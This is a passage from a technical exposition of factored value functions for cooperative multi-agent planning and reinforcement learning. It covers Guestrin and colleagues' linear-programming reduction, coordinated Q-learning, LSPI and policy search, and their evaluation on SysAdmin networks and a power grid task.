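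To choose actions, the team needs to know what the sum will be worth at the next step. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each basis function can be handled separately. Its backprojection is

$$g_j(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, h_j(x')$$

The formula sums over every possible next state, but most of this sum simplifies. If $h_3$ depends only on whether machine 3 works, we can first sum over the possible outcomes for the other machines, whose probabilities add up to 1. This leaves the probability that machine 3 works at the next step. So $g_3$ is 1 if the administrator reboots machine 3, and otherwise it is one of the four probabilities above, depending on whether machines 2 and 3 are working now.

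The scope of a backprojection is the set of parents of the variables in the basis function. In the team version of SysAdmin on a one-way ring, the backprojection of a function of two neighboring machines' statuses depends on three consecutive statuses and two agents' actions, which gives 3³ × 2² = 108 combinations regardless of the ring's length. The scope grows by only one step because the planner backprojects each basis function once and uses the weights to account for the rest of the future.

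### Finding the weights with a linear program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. There is a classic way to solve an MDP with one. The unknowns are the values $V(x)$ of all the states, and the program is

$$\text{minimize } \sum_x \alpha(x) V(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a) V(x') \ \text{ for all } x, a$$

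The inequalities require each state's value to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for every action. Any $V$ that satisfies them is at least as large as the optimal value function in every state. The optimal value function also satisfies them, so it is the smallest solution, and the minimization finds it. The state weights $\alpha(x)$ must be positive, but in this exact version the choice of weights doesn't affect the answer.

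In 1985 Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann replaced $V$ in this program with a weighted sum of basis functions, so the only unknowns are the weights $w_j$. Including the constant function guarantees that some solution exists, because raising its weight by 1 raises the left side of every inequality by 1 and the right side by only $\gamma$.

Two machines are enough to see what the approximate program does. Suppose each is the other's neighbor, nobody can reboot them, each earns 1 per step while it works, and $\gamma = 0.9$. By symmetry, both machines get the same weight $w$, and the constant function gets a weight $w_0$. If both machines work, the expected number working at the next step is 1.8, so the inequality for that state is

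$$w_0 + 2w \ge 2 + 0.9\,(w_0 + 1.8w)$$

The states with one working machine or none give similar inequalities. If all four states count equally in the objective, the solution is $w = 4.26$ and $w_0 = 3.83$. With so few states, we can also compute the true values directly.

| Machines working | True value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.82 | 12.34 |
| One | 3.98 | 8.09 |
| Neither | 1.93 | 3.83 |

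The approximation is too high everywhere, as the inequalities require. It also does not capture how the machines interact. The first working machine adds 2.05 to the true value and the second adds 5.84, because a machine whose neighbor has failed will probably fail soon. The approximation has to add 4.26 for each. Adding a basis function that equals 1 when both machines work would remove the error, since the three weights could then match all three values.

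### Replacing billions of inequalities

Schweitzer and Seidmann's program has few unknowns but still one inequality for every state-action pair. For a team of thirty, that is 4.6 × 10^37 inequalities, as many as the full Q-table has entries. Guestrin and colleagues got rid of them in two steps.

They first moved everything to one side. All the inequalities hold exactly when the one that comes closest to failing holds, so a single condition can replace them:

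$$0 \ge \max_{x,a}\Big[R(x,a) + \sum_j w_j\big(\gamma g_j(x,a) - h_j(x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward, the basis functions and their backprojections have small scopes, so if the weights were known, variable elimination could find this maximum by treating the state variables like the agents' actions. But the planner has to solve for the weights, and a maximum of expressions that contain unknowns isn't a linear inequality.

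The other step avoids this by performing the elimination inside the linear program. Consider the inequalities for rebooting nothing in the ring of four, where machine 4 earns 2 per step and the others earn 1. The condition of machine 4 appears in its own reward, in the term for machine 4, and in the term for machine 1, which follows it in the ring. If machines 1 and 3 both work, these three add up to $2 - 0.19w_4 - 0.19w_1$ when machine 4 works and $0.081w_4 - 0.55w_1$ when it has failed.

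Ordinary elimination would now record the larger of the two, but we can't tell which one that is without knowing the weights. So we add a new unknown, $u_{11}$, to the program and require it to be at least as large as both:

$$u_{11} \ge 2 - 0.19w_4 - 0.19w_1, \qquad u_{11} \ge 0.081w_4 - 0.55w_1$$

Both inequalities are linear. The other three combinations of conditions for machines 1 and 3 each get their own unknown and two inequalities. These four unknowns replace all the terms that involve machine 4, just as a new table did in ordinary elimination. Machines 3, 2 and 1 are then eliminated in the same way, and a last inequality requires the final result to be at most 0.

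A solver could set $u_{11}$ above the larger expression, but that would only make the last inequality harder to satisfy, so it can't allow any weights that the original program rules out. Conversely, if some weights satisfy all the original inequalities, setting each new unknown to the true maximum satisfies all the new ones. The two programs therefore allow exactly the same weights, and the reduction adds no error beyond that of the basis functions.

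With four machines, the new program is larger than the original. Eliminating the machines takes 8, 8, 4 and 2 inequalities, and one final inequality brings the total to 23 for each action. The administrator has five possible actions, so the new program needs 115 inequalities. The original needs only 80, one for each pair of the 16 states and five actions. Guestrin and colleagues also count 149 unknowns in the new program, compared with five in the original. But each additional machine adds only eight inequalities per action to the new program, while it doubles the number of states.

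| Machines in the ring | Inequalities, one per state and action | Inequalities after elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 115 |
| 10 | 11,264 | 781 |
| 20 | 22 million | 3,171 |
| 30 | 33 billion | 7,161 |

The new program also contains equations that only give names to known expressions, about 3,800 of them for thirty machines.

These counts are for a single administrator, whose actions the program goes through one at a time. A team has too many joint actions for that. Guestrin and colleagues made each agent's action another variable in the maximization, so the solver eliminates the choice of whether to reboot machine 3 in the same way as it eliminates the machine's condition. One maximum then covers every state and joint action.

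The program's size grows exponentially with the induced width of a graph that contains the state variables as well as the actions. Agents choosing a joint action already know the state, so they work with a smaller graph. A network can therefore be too densely connected to plan for, even if its agents could easily coordinate once they had their local Q-functions.

The objective must also be reduced, because it sums the approximate values of all the states. Exchanging the order of the sums turns it into $\sum_j \alpha_j w_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the average of $h_j$ under the state weights. If all states have equal weight, a function that is 1 when a machine works and 0 otherwise has an average of one half.

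### Reading off the local Q-functions

Once the solver has found the weights, the local Q-functions take almost no further work. The planner assigns each basis function to one agent. Agent $i$'s local Q-function is its own reward plus the discounted, weighted backprojections of its basis functions:

$$Q_i(x,a) = R_i(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{j \text{ assigned to } i} w_j\, g_j(x,a)$$

The planner computes the local functions once, before the team starts to act. The agents then use them at every time step to choose a joint action by variable elimination.

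The choice of basis functions also determines which agents must coordinate. Guestrin and colleagues tested two sets. The "single" basis has one function for each value of each machine's status and load. The "pair" basis adds one for every combination of two neighboring machines' statuses. With the single basis, every backprojection in SysAdmin contains only one agent's action, because a reboot directly affects only one machine. The coordination graph then has no edges, and each agent can pick its best action without communicating. Its choice still partly accounts for its neighbors, because the weight on its machine's status comes from a linear program that covers the whole network.

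With the pair basis, some local Q-functions depend on two agents' actions, so neighbors have to coordinate. A more accurate value function often requires more communication between the agents. Guestrin presents this as an advantage because the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which agents should communicate.

### How far to trust the approximation

The reduction of the linear program is exact, but this doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the original program may itself have a poor solution. That solution depends on the state weights $\alpha$, unlike in the exact version. If the basis functions can't fit all the states well, these weights determine which states get the better fit.

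Daniela Pucci de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy gave a partial answer in 2001. They proved that the program's $\alpha$-weighted average error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error of the best possible weighted sum of the same basis functions. So if some weights fit the value function well everywhere, the program will find reasonable ones. In the two-machine example, the largest error of the best possible sum is 0.95, so the bound on the average error is 19, while the actual average error is 3.2. The bound can be very loose, since the multiplier is 40 at the discount factor of 0.95 common in these experiments.

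The values matter only because they are used to choose actions. De Farias and Van Roy bounded the loss from acting on the approximation by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its average error, this time with each state weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it. This suggests choosing an $\alpha$ that emphasizes the states the team will encounter, but those states aren't known before the program is solved.

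Guestrin proved a bound on the policy's loss that avoids this additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound depends on how well the basis functions can represent the value of the policy that the program produces, so it can't be evaluated in advance either. But it shows that the method also works well when the basis functions fit the optimal value function badly, as long as they fit the value of that policy well.

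The 2003 journal paper by Guestrin and colleagues presents an alternative with stronger guarantees, an approximate version of policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for that estimate. In the approximate version, the estimation step chooses the weights that minimize the largest gap, over all states, between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The known bounds on a policy's loss involve this largest error, called the max-norm, whereas earlier methods minimized squared errors. Finding the weights is again a linear program with inequalities for every state, and the same elimination technique reduces its size.

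If the weights stop changing, as they did in all the experiments in the paper, the final policy loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the remaining inconsistency. The last linear program produces this figure as a by-product. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the multiplier is 38, so even a small inconsistency allows a large loss.

For networks small enough to solve exactly, the policies were much better than such bounds suggest. On a star-shaped network with one server and up to six clients, the approximate values had a relative error of 12%, but the policy was as good as the optimal one. On a one-way ring of eight machines with pair functions, the values were off by about 10% and the policy lost 6%. On the same ring, an older method of Koller and Parr, which minimizes squared errors, had a value error of 12% and a policy loss of 9%. Inaccurate values can still produce a good policy because an error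 that shifts the values of all available actions equally doesn't change which action has the highest value.

A drawback of policy iteration is that it has to write the policy out as a list of rules, such as "if the server is faulty, fix the server; otherwise fix any other faulty machine". This list stays short only if each action affects few variables, and every rule adds two rounds of elimination to the linear program. In their 2001 paper, Guestrin and colleagues compared policy iteration with the direct linear program for a lone administrator on one-way rings of up to 32 machines, the largest of which has over four billion states. When both methods used single-machine functions, policy iteration produced slightly better policies at some network sizes. But the direct linear program with functions of three consecutive machines took less time than this and produced much better policies. In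 these experiments, computing time was therefore better spent on adding basis functions than on policy iteration.

### Sums compared with decision diagrams

Boutilier and colleagues had instead represented value functions compactly with decision trees, and later with the more compact decision diagrams. Both test one variable after another until they reach a leaf that holds a value. The structure grows automatically during planning, so nobody has to choose basis functions. But a diagram with $k$ leaves can represent only $k$ different values, while a sum of $k$ functions can represent exponentially many.

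Guestrin and colleagues tested their linear program against Apricodd, a planner based on decision diagrams, on two artificial problems that Boutilier and colleagues had designed as the best and worst cases for their own approach. Both have $n$ yes-or-no variables and give a reward only when all of them are true. In the worst case, the optimal policy counts through all the binary numbers, so every state is a different distance from the reward and has a different value. Apricodd's running time grew exponentially, while the linear program found an optimal policy in polynomial time with only $n+1$ basis functions. In the best case, both methods found the same policy and Apricodd was faster.

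They also compared the two on the SysAdmin variant with random packets, in which a single administrator reboots at most one machine at a time. The methods performed about equally well on networks of up to four or five machines. On larger networks, Apricodd became much slower and its policies got worse, because it had to give the same value to more and more states that differed in important ways. Poor settings are an unlikely explanation, because Apricodd had been tuned at length with help from two of its developers.

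### Planning for teams of up to thirty

Guestrin and colleagues tested their policies mainly on the team version of SysAdmin, with up to 30 agents and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared them with two learning methods that Jeff Schneider and colleagues had published in 1999. In both methods, each agent learns its own value function but also considers its neighbors' rewards (the distributed reward method) or value estimates (distributed value functions). Each method had 10,000 learning steps, and each agent observed only the status and load of its own machine.

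The optimal policy was infeasible to compute for networks of this size, so an upper limit on its value was computed by removing the harm that machines do to their neighbors. No policy can do better in the real network than the best policy does in this easier one. The limit is loose because that harm is substantial. A policy whose value is close to the limit must be close to optimal, but one that falls short may still be optimal.

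On both network shapes tested, a star and a ring of rings, policies computed with the single basis earned significantly more than those from either learning method and came close to the upper limit. On the star, the pair basis did better still. Its policy reboots a faulty server even in the middle of a job, because the server endangers every client. It lets a faulty client, which endangers no other machine, run until the client finishes its job or dies.

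The paper calls the comparison with the single basis fair because none of these agents communicate while acting. But the comparison favored the linear program in other ways. The linear program used an exact model of the network, while the other methods had to learn from experience. Agents with the single basis also see the status of any machine that can harm theirs, because that status is in the scope of their local Q-functions. The results therefore show the combined benefit of the model, the extra observations and the global optimization.

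Guestrin later compared the policies with the optimal policy on rings of one to three machines, using 20 simulated runs of 100 steps for each estimate. With three machines, the optimal policy had a value of 4.16 per agent. The policy from the pair basis had an estimated value of 4.16 ± 0.16, and the policy from the single basis 3.96 ± 0.24. For one and two machines, the estimates were slightly above the optimum because of sampling noise. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the policy from the single basis is worse than the optimal one.

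Guestrin also tried keeping the original program but including only a random sample of its inequalities, an approach de Farias and Van Roy had proposed and analyzed. He gave this sampled program the same basis functions and running time as the factored program. The two did about equally well on small networks, but the sampled program's policies deteriorated as the network grew, and eventually even its pair basis did worse than the factored program's single basis. He drew the sample uniformly, and acknowledges that a better-chosen sample might have narrowed the gap. Sampling has the advantage of also working for problems without factored structure.

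In the 2001 experiments, running time grew linearly with the number of agents for each type of network and basis. When Guestrin repeated the tests with a new implementation, he found quadratic growth, while the time for an exact solution grew exponentially. Linear and quadratic growth are both manageable, but they depend on the induced width staying the same as the network grows. On the ring of rings, where each machine in a central ring also belongs to another ring, the width with the pair basis was too large for the program to be practical. The agents there had to use the single basis, so their policies involved no explicit coordination.

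## Coordinated reinforcement learning: learning the local Q-functions from experience

The linear program requires the probability of each effect of each action, and for many real systems nobody has those probabilities. Designers can sometimes set the numbers in the local functions by hand. Kok's robot soccer team, whose value rules were tuned by hand, won the 2003 RoboCup simulation league against 45 other teams. According to Guestrin, it scored 177 goals and conceded 7. But hand-tuning only works when people already know what good play looks like. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* showed how a team can instead learn the numbers from the results of its actions.

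The team's experience consists of records $(x,a,r,x')$ of a state, the joint action the team took there, the total reward it received and the next state. The designer still decides which variables and actions each local Q-function depends on. The actions must still be discrete, but the state variables can now be continuous, such as a voltage or a position, because the agents substitute the observed state into the local Q-functions before they choose their actions.

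A team could also use its records to estimate a transition model and then plan with it. Guestrin describes this approach as often more stable and better at deciding what to explore, while learning without a model is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. He and his colleagues chose to learn without a model and adapted three single-agent algorithms: Q-learning, least-squares policy iteration and policy search. Each has a step that runs through all the available actions, which is infeasible for a team, so they replaced that step with elimination on the coordination graph.

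### Q-learning with one shared error

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate $Q(x,a)$ with the value that its latest experience suggests, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\Delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)$$

The agent then moves its estimate a small part of the way toward the new value, $Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The estimates converge to the optimal Q-function if the agent has a table entry for each state-action pair, keeps trying every pair, and reduces $\alpha$ at a suitable rate. A team can't meet these conditions because the table would be too large.

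It can instead store a sum of local functions, each with its own adjustable weights:

$$Q(x,a) = \sum_j Q_j(x_j,a_j;\,w_j)$$

The weights $w_j$ may be the entries of a small table or the parameters of a neural network. To improve them, the team treats the new value as a fixed target and takes a step that reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$. The derivative of this error with respect to $w_j$ is $-\Delta$ times the derivative of the whole sum. But $w_j$ appears in only one term of the sum, so the derivatives of all the other terms are zero, and the update becomes

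$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,\Delta\,\nabla_{w_j} Q_j(x_j,a_j;\,w_j)$$

(The symposium version by Guestrin and colleagues has $Q$ in place of the old weights on the right-hand side, a misprint that Guestrin corrected in his thesis.)

Agent $j$ can therefore update its weights without knowing the form of its teammates' functions. One agent could use a neural network while another uses a table. If two local functions shared weights, the derivative with respect to those weights would include a term from each function, and the agents would have to exchange these terms.

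Each agent needs only $\Delta$, which is the same for the whole team, and the variables and actions in the scope of its own function. The total reward and the current estimate $Q(x,a)$ are sums, so the agents can compute them by passing running totals along the graph. The agents use variable elimination to find the value of the next state, which is a maximum over all joint actions. Elimination also gives them the joint action that achieves this maximum, which they can carry out at the next step unless they explore, so learning requires no maximization beyond the one the team already needs to act.

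Suppose the agents in the four-agent example take the joint action (0,0,1,1), whose estimated value is 10, and receive a total reward of 3. If the best joint action in the next state is also worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$, so $\Delta = 12 - 10 = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, each agent adds 0.1 to the table entry it used. $Q_1(0,0)$ rises from 2 to 2.1, $Q_2(0,1)$ from 4 to 4.1, $Q_3(0,1)$ from 3 to 3.1 and $Q_4(1,1)$ from 1 to 1.1. The team's estimate rises by 0.4, which is a fifth of the error even though the step size is a twentieth, because all four agents apply the step.

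With $n$ tables, the sum moves by $n\alpha$ times the error, so a step size that is safe for one agent may be far too large for a team. This may explain a poor result from Kok and Vlassis in 2006. They tested the shared-error update on teams of twelve agents with four actions each, which faced the same situation at every step and had to learn which joint action gave the highest reward. After 15,000 rounds, the learned joint actions earned about 41% of the best possible reward on the sparsest graphs and 44% on somewhat denser ones, roughly what a team would earn by acting at random. Kok and Vlassis explain that each local function is updated with the whole team's reward, so the sum overestimates that reward and the Q-values grow far too large. They then trained each local function on its own error.

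They used a step size of 0.2 for every method. With twelve tables, each update moves the sum by 2.4 times the error. If a joint action gives a reward of 100 and its estimate starts at 0, the first update raises the estimate to 240, the second lowers it to −96, and each further update makes the error 1.4 times as large. With a step size below one sixth, the error would shrink when the same joint action is repeated. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against sharing the error, though it shows that the method needs more careful tuning as the team grows.

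Even with a suitable step size, the weights may not converge, as with almost every form of Q-learning that approximates the Q-function instead of storing it in a full table. In the symposium version, Guestrin and colleagues expect their method to perform about as well as ordinary Q-learning with a weighted sum of basis functions, but acknowledge that this "remains to be verified experimentally". Neither that version nor Guestrin's thesis reports an experiment with the method.

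### Least-squares policy iteration from stored samples

Q-learning uses each record once and then discards it. *Model-Free Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2001) proposed LSPI, a single-agent method that stores the records and uses all of them to evaluate each successive policy. The records can come from any source. In one test, LSPI learned to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal from a fairly small number of completely random trials.

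The Q-function is a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i(x,a)$, which depend on actions as well as state variables. If we write the basis functions as a column $\phi$ and the weights as a column $w$, then $Q(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^{\top} w$. For a given policy $\pi$, we would like $Q(x,a)$ to equal $r + \gamma\, Q(x',\pi(x'))$ in every record. This is usually impossible, because chance affects the next state and there are far fewer weights than records. LSPI asks for less. For each basis function, it requires the errors, multiplied by the value of that function, to add up to zero over all the records:

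$$\sum_{\text{records}} \phi(x,a)\Big[r + \gamma\,\phi(x',\pi(x'))^{\top} w - \phi(x,a)^{\top} w\Big] = 0$$

For example, if a basis function equals 1 when the team reboots machine 3 and 0 otherwise, the errors must average zero over the records in which the team rebooted machine 3. Collecting the terms that contain $w$ gives a system of linear equations, $Aw = b$, with

$$A = \sum_{\text{records}} \phi(x,a)\big(\phi(x,a) - \gamma\,\phi(x',\pi(x'))\big)^{\top}, \qquad b = \sum_{\text{records}} r\,\phi(x,a)$$

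The simplest case is a single basis function that always equals 1. With $L$ records, $A$ is $L(1-\gamma)$ and $b$ is the sum of the rewards, so the weight is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. An average reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the correct value, 20. With $k$ basis functions, $A$ is a $k \times k$ matrix, however many states and joint actions there are.

LSPI starts with some weights and takes the greedy policy for the resulting Q-function. It then builds $A$ and $b$ for this policy, solves for new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

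The records remain usable when the policy changes because they describe how the environment responded to an action, and that response doesn't depend on what the team would do later. Suppose a record shows that the team rebooted machine 3 and that machine 4 was faulty at the next step. The old policy leaves machine 4 alone in that state, but the new one reboots it. LSPI keeps the record and changes only the joint action it uses to value the next state. This changes $A$ but not $b$ in any round.

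To extend LSPI to a team, Guestrin and colleagues assign each basis function to an agent and let it depend on the actions of only a few agents. The learned Q-function is then a sum of local functions. The only step that doesn't carry over directly from the single-agent version is finding the greedy joint action $\pi(x')$ for each record, since there are too many joint actions to try. Elimination finds this action, but it must run once per record in every round, so 9,000 records require 9,000 eliminations per round. This is manageable if the coordination graph is sparse.

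Unlike Q-learning, this method needs a central computer during learning. Each entry of $A$ multiplies one basis function by another, and the two may belong to agents far apart in the network. To fill in $A$, the computer has to collect the values of all the agents' basis functions for every record, including those for joint actions that an intermediate policy selected but the team never took. Once the weights are known, the agents can choose their actions by exchanging messages as before.

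LSPI has no step size, so it can't overshoot the way the shared-error update can. Guestrin considers it more stable than Q-learning and somewhat easier to debug. But a small error in the Q-values can change which joint action looks best, and the next policy may then be quite different from the last. As a result, LSPI tends to change its policy in large steps.

*Learning in Zero-Sum Team Markov Games Using Factored Value Functions* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) extends factored value functions to games between two teams, where one team's gain is the other's loss. The method requires full observation of the state and communication during learning, but each team can carry out its learned policy in a distributed way. The designer can choose simple value functions that need little or no communication between teammates, or richer ones that need more.

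### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy search avoids these jumps by changing the policy a little at a time in whatever direction increases the expected reward. For this to work, small changes in the weights must have small effects on behavior. A greedy policy doesn't have this property, because a tiny change in the Q-values may do nothing at all or may switch the team to a different joint action. Guestrin therefore replaces it with a softmax policy, which chooses joint actions at random but favors those with high values:

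$$\rho(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)/T}}, \qquad Q(x,a) = \sum_j Q_j(x_j,a_j)$$

The temperature $T$ controls the randomness. At low temperatures, the team almost always takes the joint action with the largest value. The search can start from a reasonable policy by using local functions from Q-learning or LSPI. Once the search changes their weights, these functions no longer estimate future reward and only determine the action probabilities.

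The sum in the denominator runs over every joint action, but elimination can handle it. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and any factor that doesn't contain agent 4's action can be moved outside the sum over that action. In the four-agent example with $T = 1$, agent 4 computes

$$f_4(a_2,a_3) = \sum_{a_4} e^{Q_2(a_2,a_4)}\,e^{Q_4(a_3,a_4)}$$

The procedure is the same as before, except that the agents multiply instead of adding, and add instead of taking a maximum. If agents 2 and 3 both choose 0, for instance, agent 4's two options have values of 3 and 4, so $f_4(0,0) = e^3 + e^4 \approx 74.7$. Agents 3 and 2 are eliminated in the same way, leaving agent 1 with about 23,240 for action 0 and 9,157 for action 1. The sum of these, about 32,398, is the denominator of the softmax, so the agents get it without extra computation. Agent 1 therefore chooses action 0 with a probability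 of 72%. In the backward pass, each agent draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the actions already drawn.

The resulting policy takes the best joint action, (0,0,1,1), 68% of the time and its rival, (1,1,0,0), which is worth 9 instead of 10, 25% of the time. The other fourteen joint actions share the remaining 7%. If each agent drew its action separately, with the same individual probabilities, the team would take the best joint action only 27% of the time and its rival less than 1% of the time. Nearly three quarters of its joint actions would be mixtures of the two plans or other poor combinations. Drawing the actions along the graph lets the team choose between the plans at random while keeping its agents on the same plan.

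The search also needs to know how each weight affects the probability of the joint action that the team has just taken. For a weight $w_i$ in agent $i$'s local function, the derivative of the logarithm of this probability is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\ln \rho(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial w_i}(x,a) - \sum_b \rho(b \mid x)\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial w_i}(x,b)\right]$$

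The second term is the average of the first over all the joint actions the policy might have taken. For example, one weight is the table entry $Q_1(0,0)$. The policy makes agents 1 and 2 both choose 0 about 71% of the time, so the derivative for this weight is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 if they have just done so and −0.71 otherwise. Elimination can also compute this average without summing over every joint action separately, because $Q_i$ depends on only a few agents. Running elimination separately for every weight would be wasteful, but Guestrin points out that a related method, which stores the intermediate results in a structure called a clique tree, produces all the derivatives in about the time of two elimination passes.

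These derivatives then go into REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The team plays out $L$ episodes of fixed length with its current policy and estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t}\gamma^s r_s\Big)\,\nabla_w \ln\rho(a_t \mid x_t)$$

The factor in parentheses is the discounted reward that the team collected from step $t$ until the end of the episode. The update therefore shifts the weights further toward making a joint action likely when more reward followed that action. As in Q-learning, every agent needs the team's total reward, but the agents do the rest of the computation by passing messages along the coordination graph.

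Policy search can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, and its estimates are noisy because an episode's reward depends on many actions and a good deal of luck. Guestrin and colleagues suggest first running LSPI on stored records, then refining the result with Q-learning or policy search while the team acts. The symposium version and the thesis don't test this combination, and all the learning experiments they report for the new algorithms use LSPI.

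### SysAdmin with far fewer samples than states

Guestrin and colleagues first tried LSPI on the SysAdmin networks from their planning experiments, so that they could compare the learned policies with the planner's. They used stars of 3 to 15 machines and rings of rings of 6 to 18 machines. They started all the machines in good status, ran a completely random policy for 15 steps, and then reset the network. Without the resets, most records would have come from the states where a random policy eventually spends its time, which may be very different from those a good policy visits.

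About $600n$ records were enough for $n$ machines. For fifteen machines, that is 9,000 records from 600 short episodes, although the network has about 205 trillion states and 32,768 joint actions. The random policy reboots each machine at half of all steps, so a machine has a 3% chance of going five steps without a reboot. A sensible policy would let working machines run for much longer, and LSPI can still estimate its value because it combines records of single steps into long sequences.

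Guestrin and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten different sets of records and evaluated each policy in 20 runs of 100 steps. On both types of network, the policies were comparable to the planner's and close to the loose upper limit on the optimal value. They were also better than the policies from two older learning methods, the distributed reward method and the method in *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999). The differences between the methods were moderate. For the star networks, all the results Guestrin plots lie between 3.7 and 4.4 per agent.

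Adding functions of pairs of neighboring machines helped the planner slightly on the star but made little difference to LSPI. The symposium version doesn't explain why, but the additional weights may have been harder to estimate from the same number of records.

### How much of the model the learner had

Guestrin and colleagues conclude that LSPI matched the planner "without any use of the model". The procedure that computed the weights did not use the model, but the basis functions in the SysAdmin experiments came from it.

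The planner's basis functions depend only on the state, whereas LSPI needs functions of the state and the joint action. For a fair comparison, the learner had to be able to represent any Q-function the planner could produce. Guestrin and colleagues ensured this by backprojecting the planner's basis functions through the known transition probabilities and adding the immediate reward. For example, one of the resulting functions gives the exact probability that machine 3's status will be good at the next step, given its present condition, its neighbor's condition and whether its agent reboots it.

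The learner therefore already had correct predictions of what each action would do one step ahead, and only had to learn the value of the predicted outcomes. For fifteen machines, the single basis has 90 functions, or about a hundred weights with the rewards included. Estimating these weights from 9,000 records is much easier than one would expect for a problem with 205 trillion states.

A team that doesn't know the probabilities could use a separate basis function for each combination of values in the same scopes. It would need to know which variables affect which, but not how strongly. On the star, a machine's next status depends on its own status, the server's status and one reboot decision, which together have 18 possible combinations of values. The variables that affect its next load also have 18. Fifteen machines would therefore need at most 540 functions, and a weighted sum of these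 could reproduce any of the model-based ones. Learning without the model looks feasible here, but it would probably need more data because it uses six times as many functions. We can't tell how much more from the figure of 600 records per machine.

The comparison with the older learning methods is also less fair than it looks, because those methods received no such predictions. The SysAdmin results are good evidence that a team with suitable basis functions can replace the linear program with samples, but weaker evidence that it can learn good policies without knowing the environment's dynamics.

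### The power grid

A second experiment, on the power grid task of Schneider and colleagues, avoids this problem. The grid contains providers with a fixed voltage, customers who each want a certain voltage, and distributors that connect them and act as the agents. At every step, an agent can double, halve or keep the resistance of each of its links. Whenever a customer receives too little voltage, the grid incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall.

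Two connected distributors can both change the resistance of the link between them, so their choices can conflict. If one halves the resistance and the other doubles it, it stays the same. The effect of one distributor's action therefore depends directly on what its neighbor does at the same time.

Guestrin describes two sets of basis functions for this task, neither of which contains transition probabilities. In the "no communication" set, the distributor at each end of a link has nine functions, one for each combination of three resistance levels and its own three actions. In the "pairwise" set, each pair of connected distributors has 27, one for each combination of the resistance level and both agents' actions. The coordination graph has no edges with the "no communication" set, so each agent chooses its actions alone, whereas the "pairwise" set requires the agents to coordinate at every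 step. LSPI learned from 10,000 records in each run.

Guestrin averaged the costs over ten runs, each with 60,000 steps and a different set of records. The pairwise functions produced near-optimal policies and lower average costs than either older method on all four grids. Policies learned without the pairwise functions were worse on average.

The comparison with the older methods does not isolate the effect of any one difference. The older agents communicate only while learning, whereas the pairwise agents also communicate each time they act. The older agents also observe more of the grid, including the direction of the voltage difference to each neighbor, while the LSPI agents observe only resistance levels. The learning algorithms differ as well, and the costs for the older methods come from Schneider and colleagues' published results.

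The comparison between the two sets of basis functions is cleaner because both teams used the same algorithm, number of records and kind of state information. The difference in average cost therefore comes mainly from whether a local function could include two agents' actions. According to Guestrin, some of the policies learned without pairwise functions were near-optimal, but most were close to random, which is why the average cost was high and varied so much between runs. Separate functions could sometimes represent a good policy on these grids, but LSPI didn't find one reliably until the functions covered both ends of a link.

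## What each local function is trained to predict

Even when every local function covers the right variables and actions, the designer still has to decide what number it should predict.

Suppose one agent's good action earns the team 4, another agent's earns 2, and their bad actions earn nothing. Each function could predict its own agent's share of the reward, which gives the good actions values of 4 and 2. Or each could predict the whole team's reward, averaged over what the other agent does. If the other agent picks at random, the good actions then have values of 5 and 4. The shared-error update of Guestrin and colleagues corrects only the sum of the two functions, so it doesn't determine either one. For example, adding 3 to every entry of one table and subtracting 3 from every entry of the other leaves the error unchanged. All three targets lead to the same joint action here, but they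 can lead to different ones when the agents' effects interact or rewards come later.

### Mixing the neighbors' values

An agent that predicts only its own future reward ignores the harm it does to its neighbors. In the distributed value functions of Schneider and colleagues, each agent observes, acts and receives reward locally, but also tells its neighbors its current value estimate. Kok and Vlassis write the update as

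$$Q_i(x_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(x_i,a_i) + \alpha\Big[R_i + \gamma \sum_{j \in \{i\} \cup \Gamma(i)} f(i,j)\,\max_{a'_j} Q_j(x'_j,a'_j)\Big]$$

where $\Gamma(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbors and $f(i,j)$ is the fraction of agent $j$'s estimate that goes to agent $i$. A common choice divides each estimate evenly between the agent and its neighbors, so on a ring each of three agents gets a third.

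Repeated sharing spreads rewards to more distant agents. On the ring, agent 3 counts its own immediate reward in full. Before discounting, it counts a third of the next step's rewards at machines 2, 3 and 4. Two steps ahead, it counts three ninths of the reward at its own machine, two ninths at machines 2 and 4, and one ninth at machines 1 and 5. The shares of each reward add up to the full reward, so the agents' targets still add up to a target for the whole team. The method's main limitation is that each table contains only one agent's action.

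Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same even division in what they call the diffusion value function. It has one component per agent:

$$V_D(x) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Gamma^{t+1} R^t \,\Big|\, x^0 = x\Big]$$

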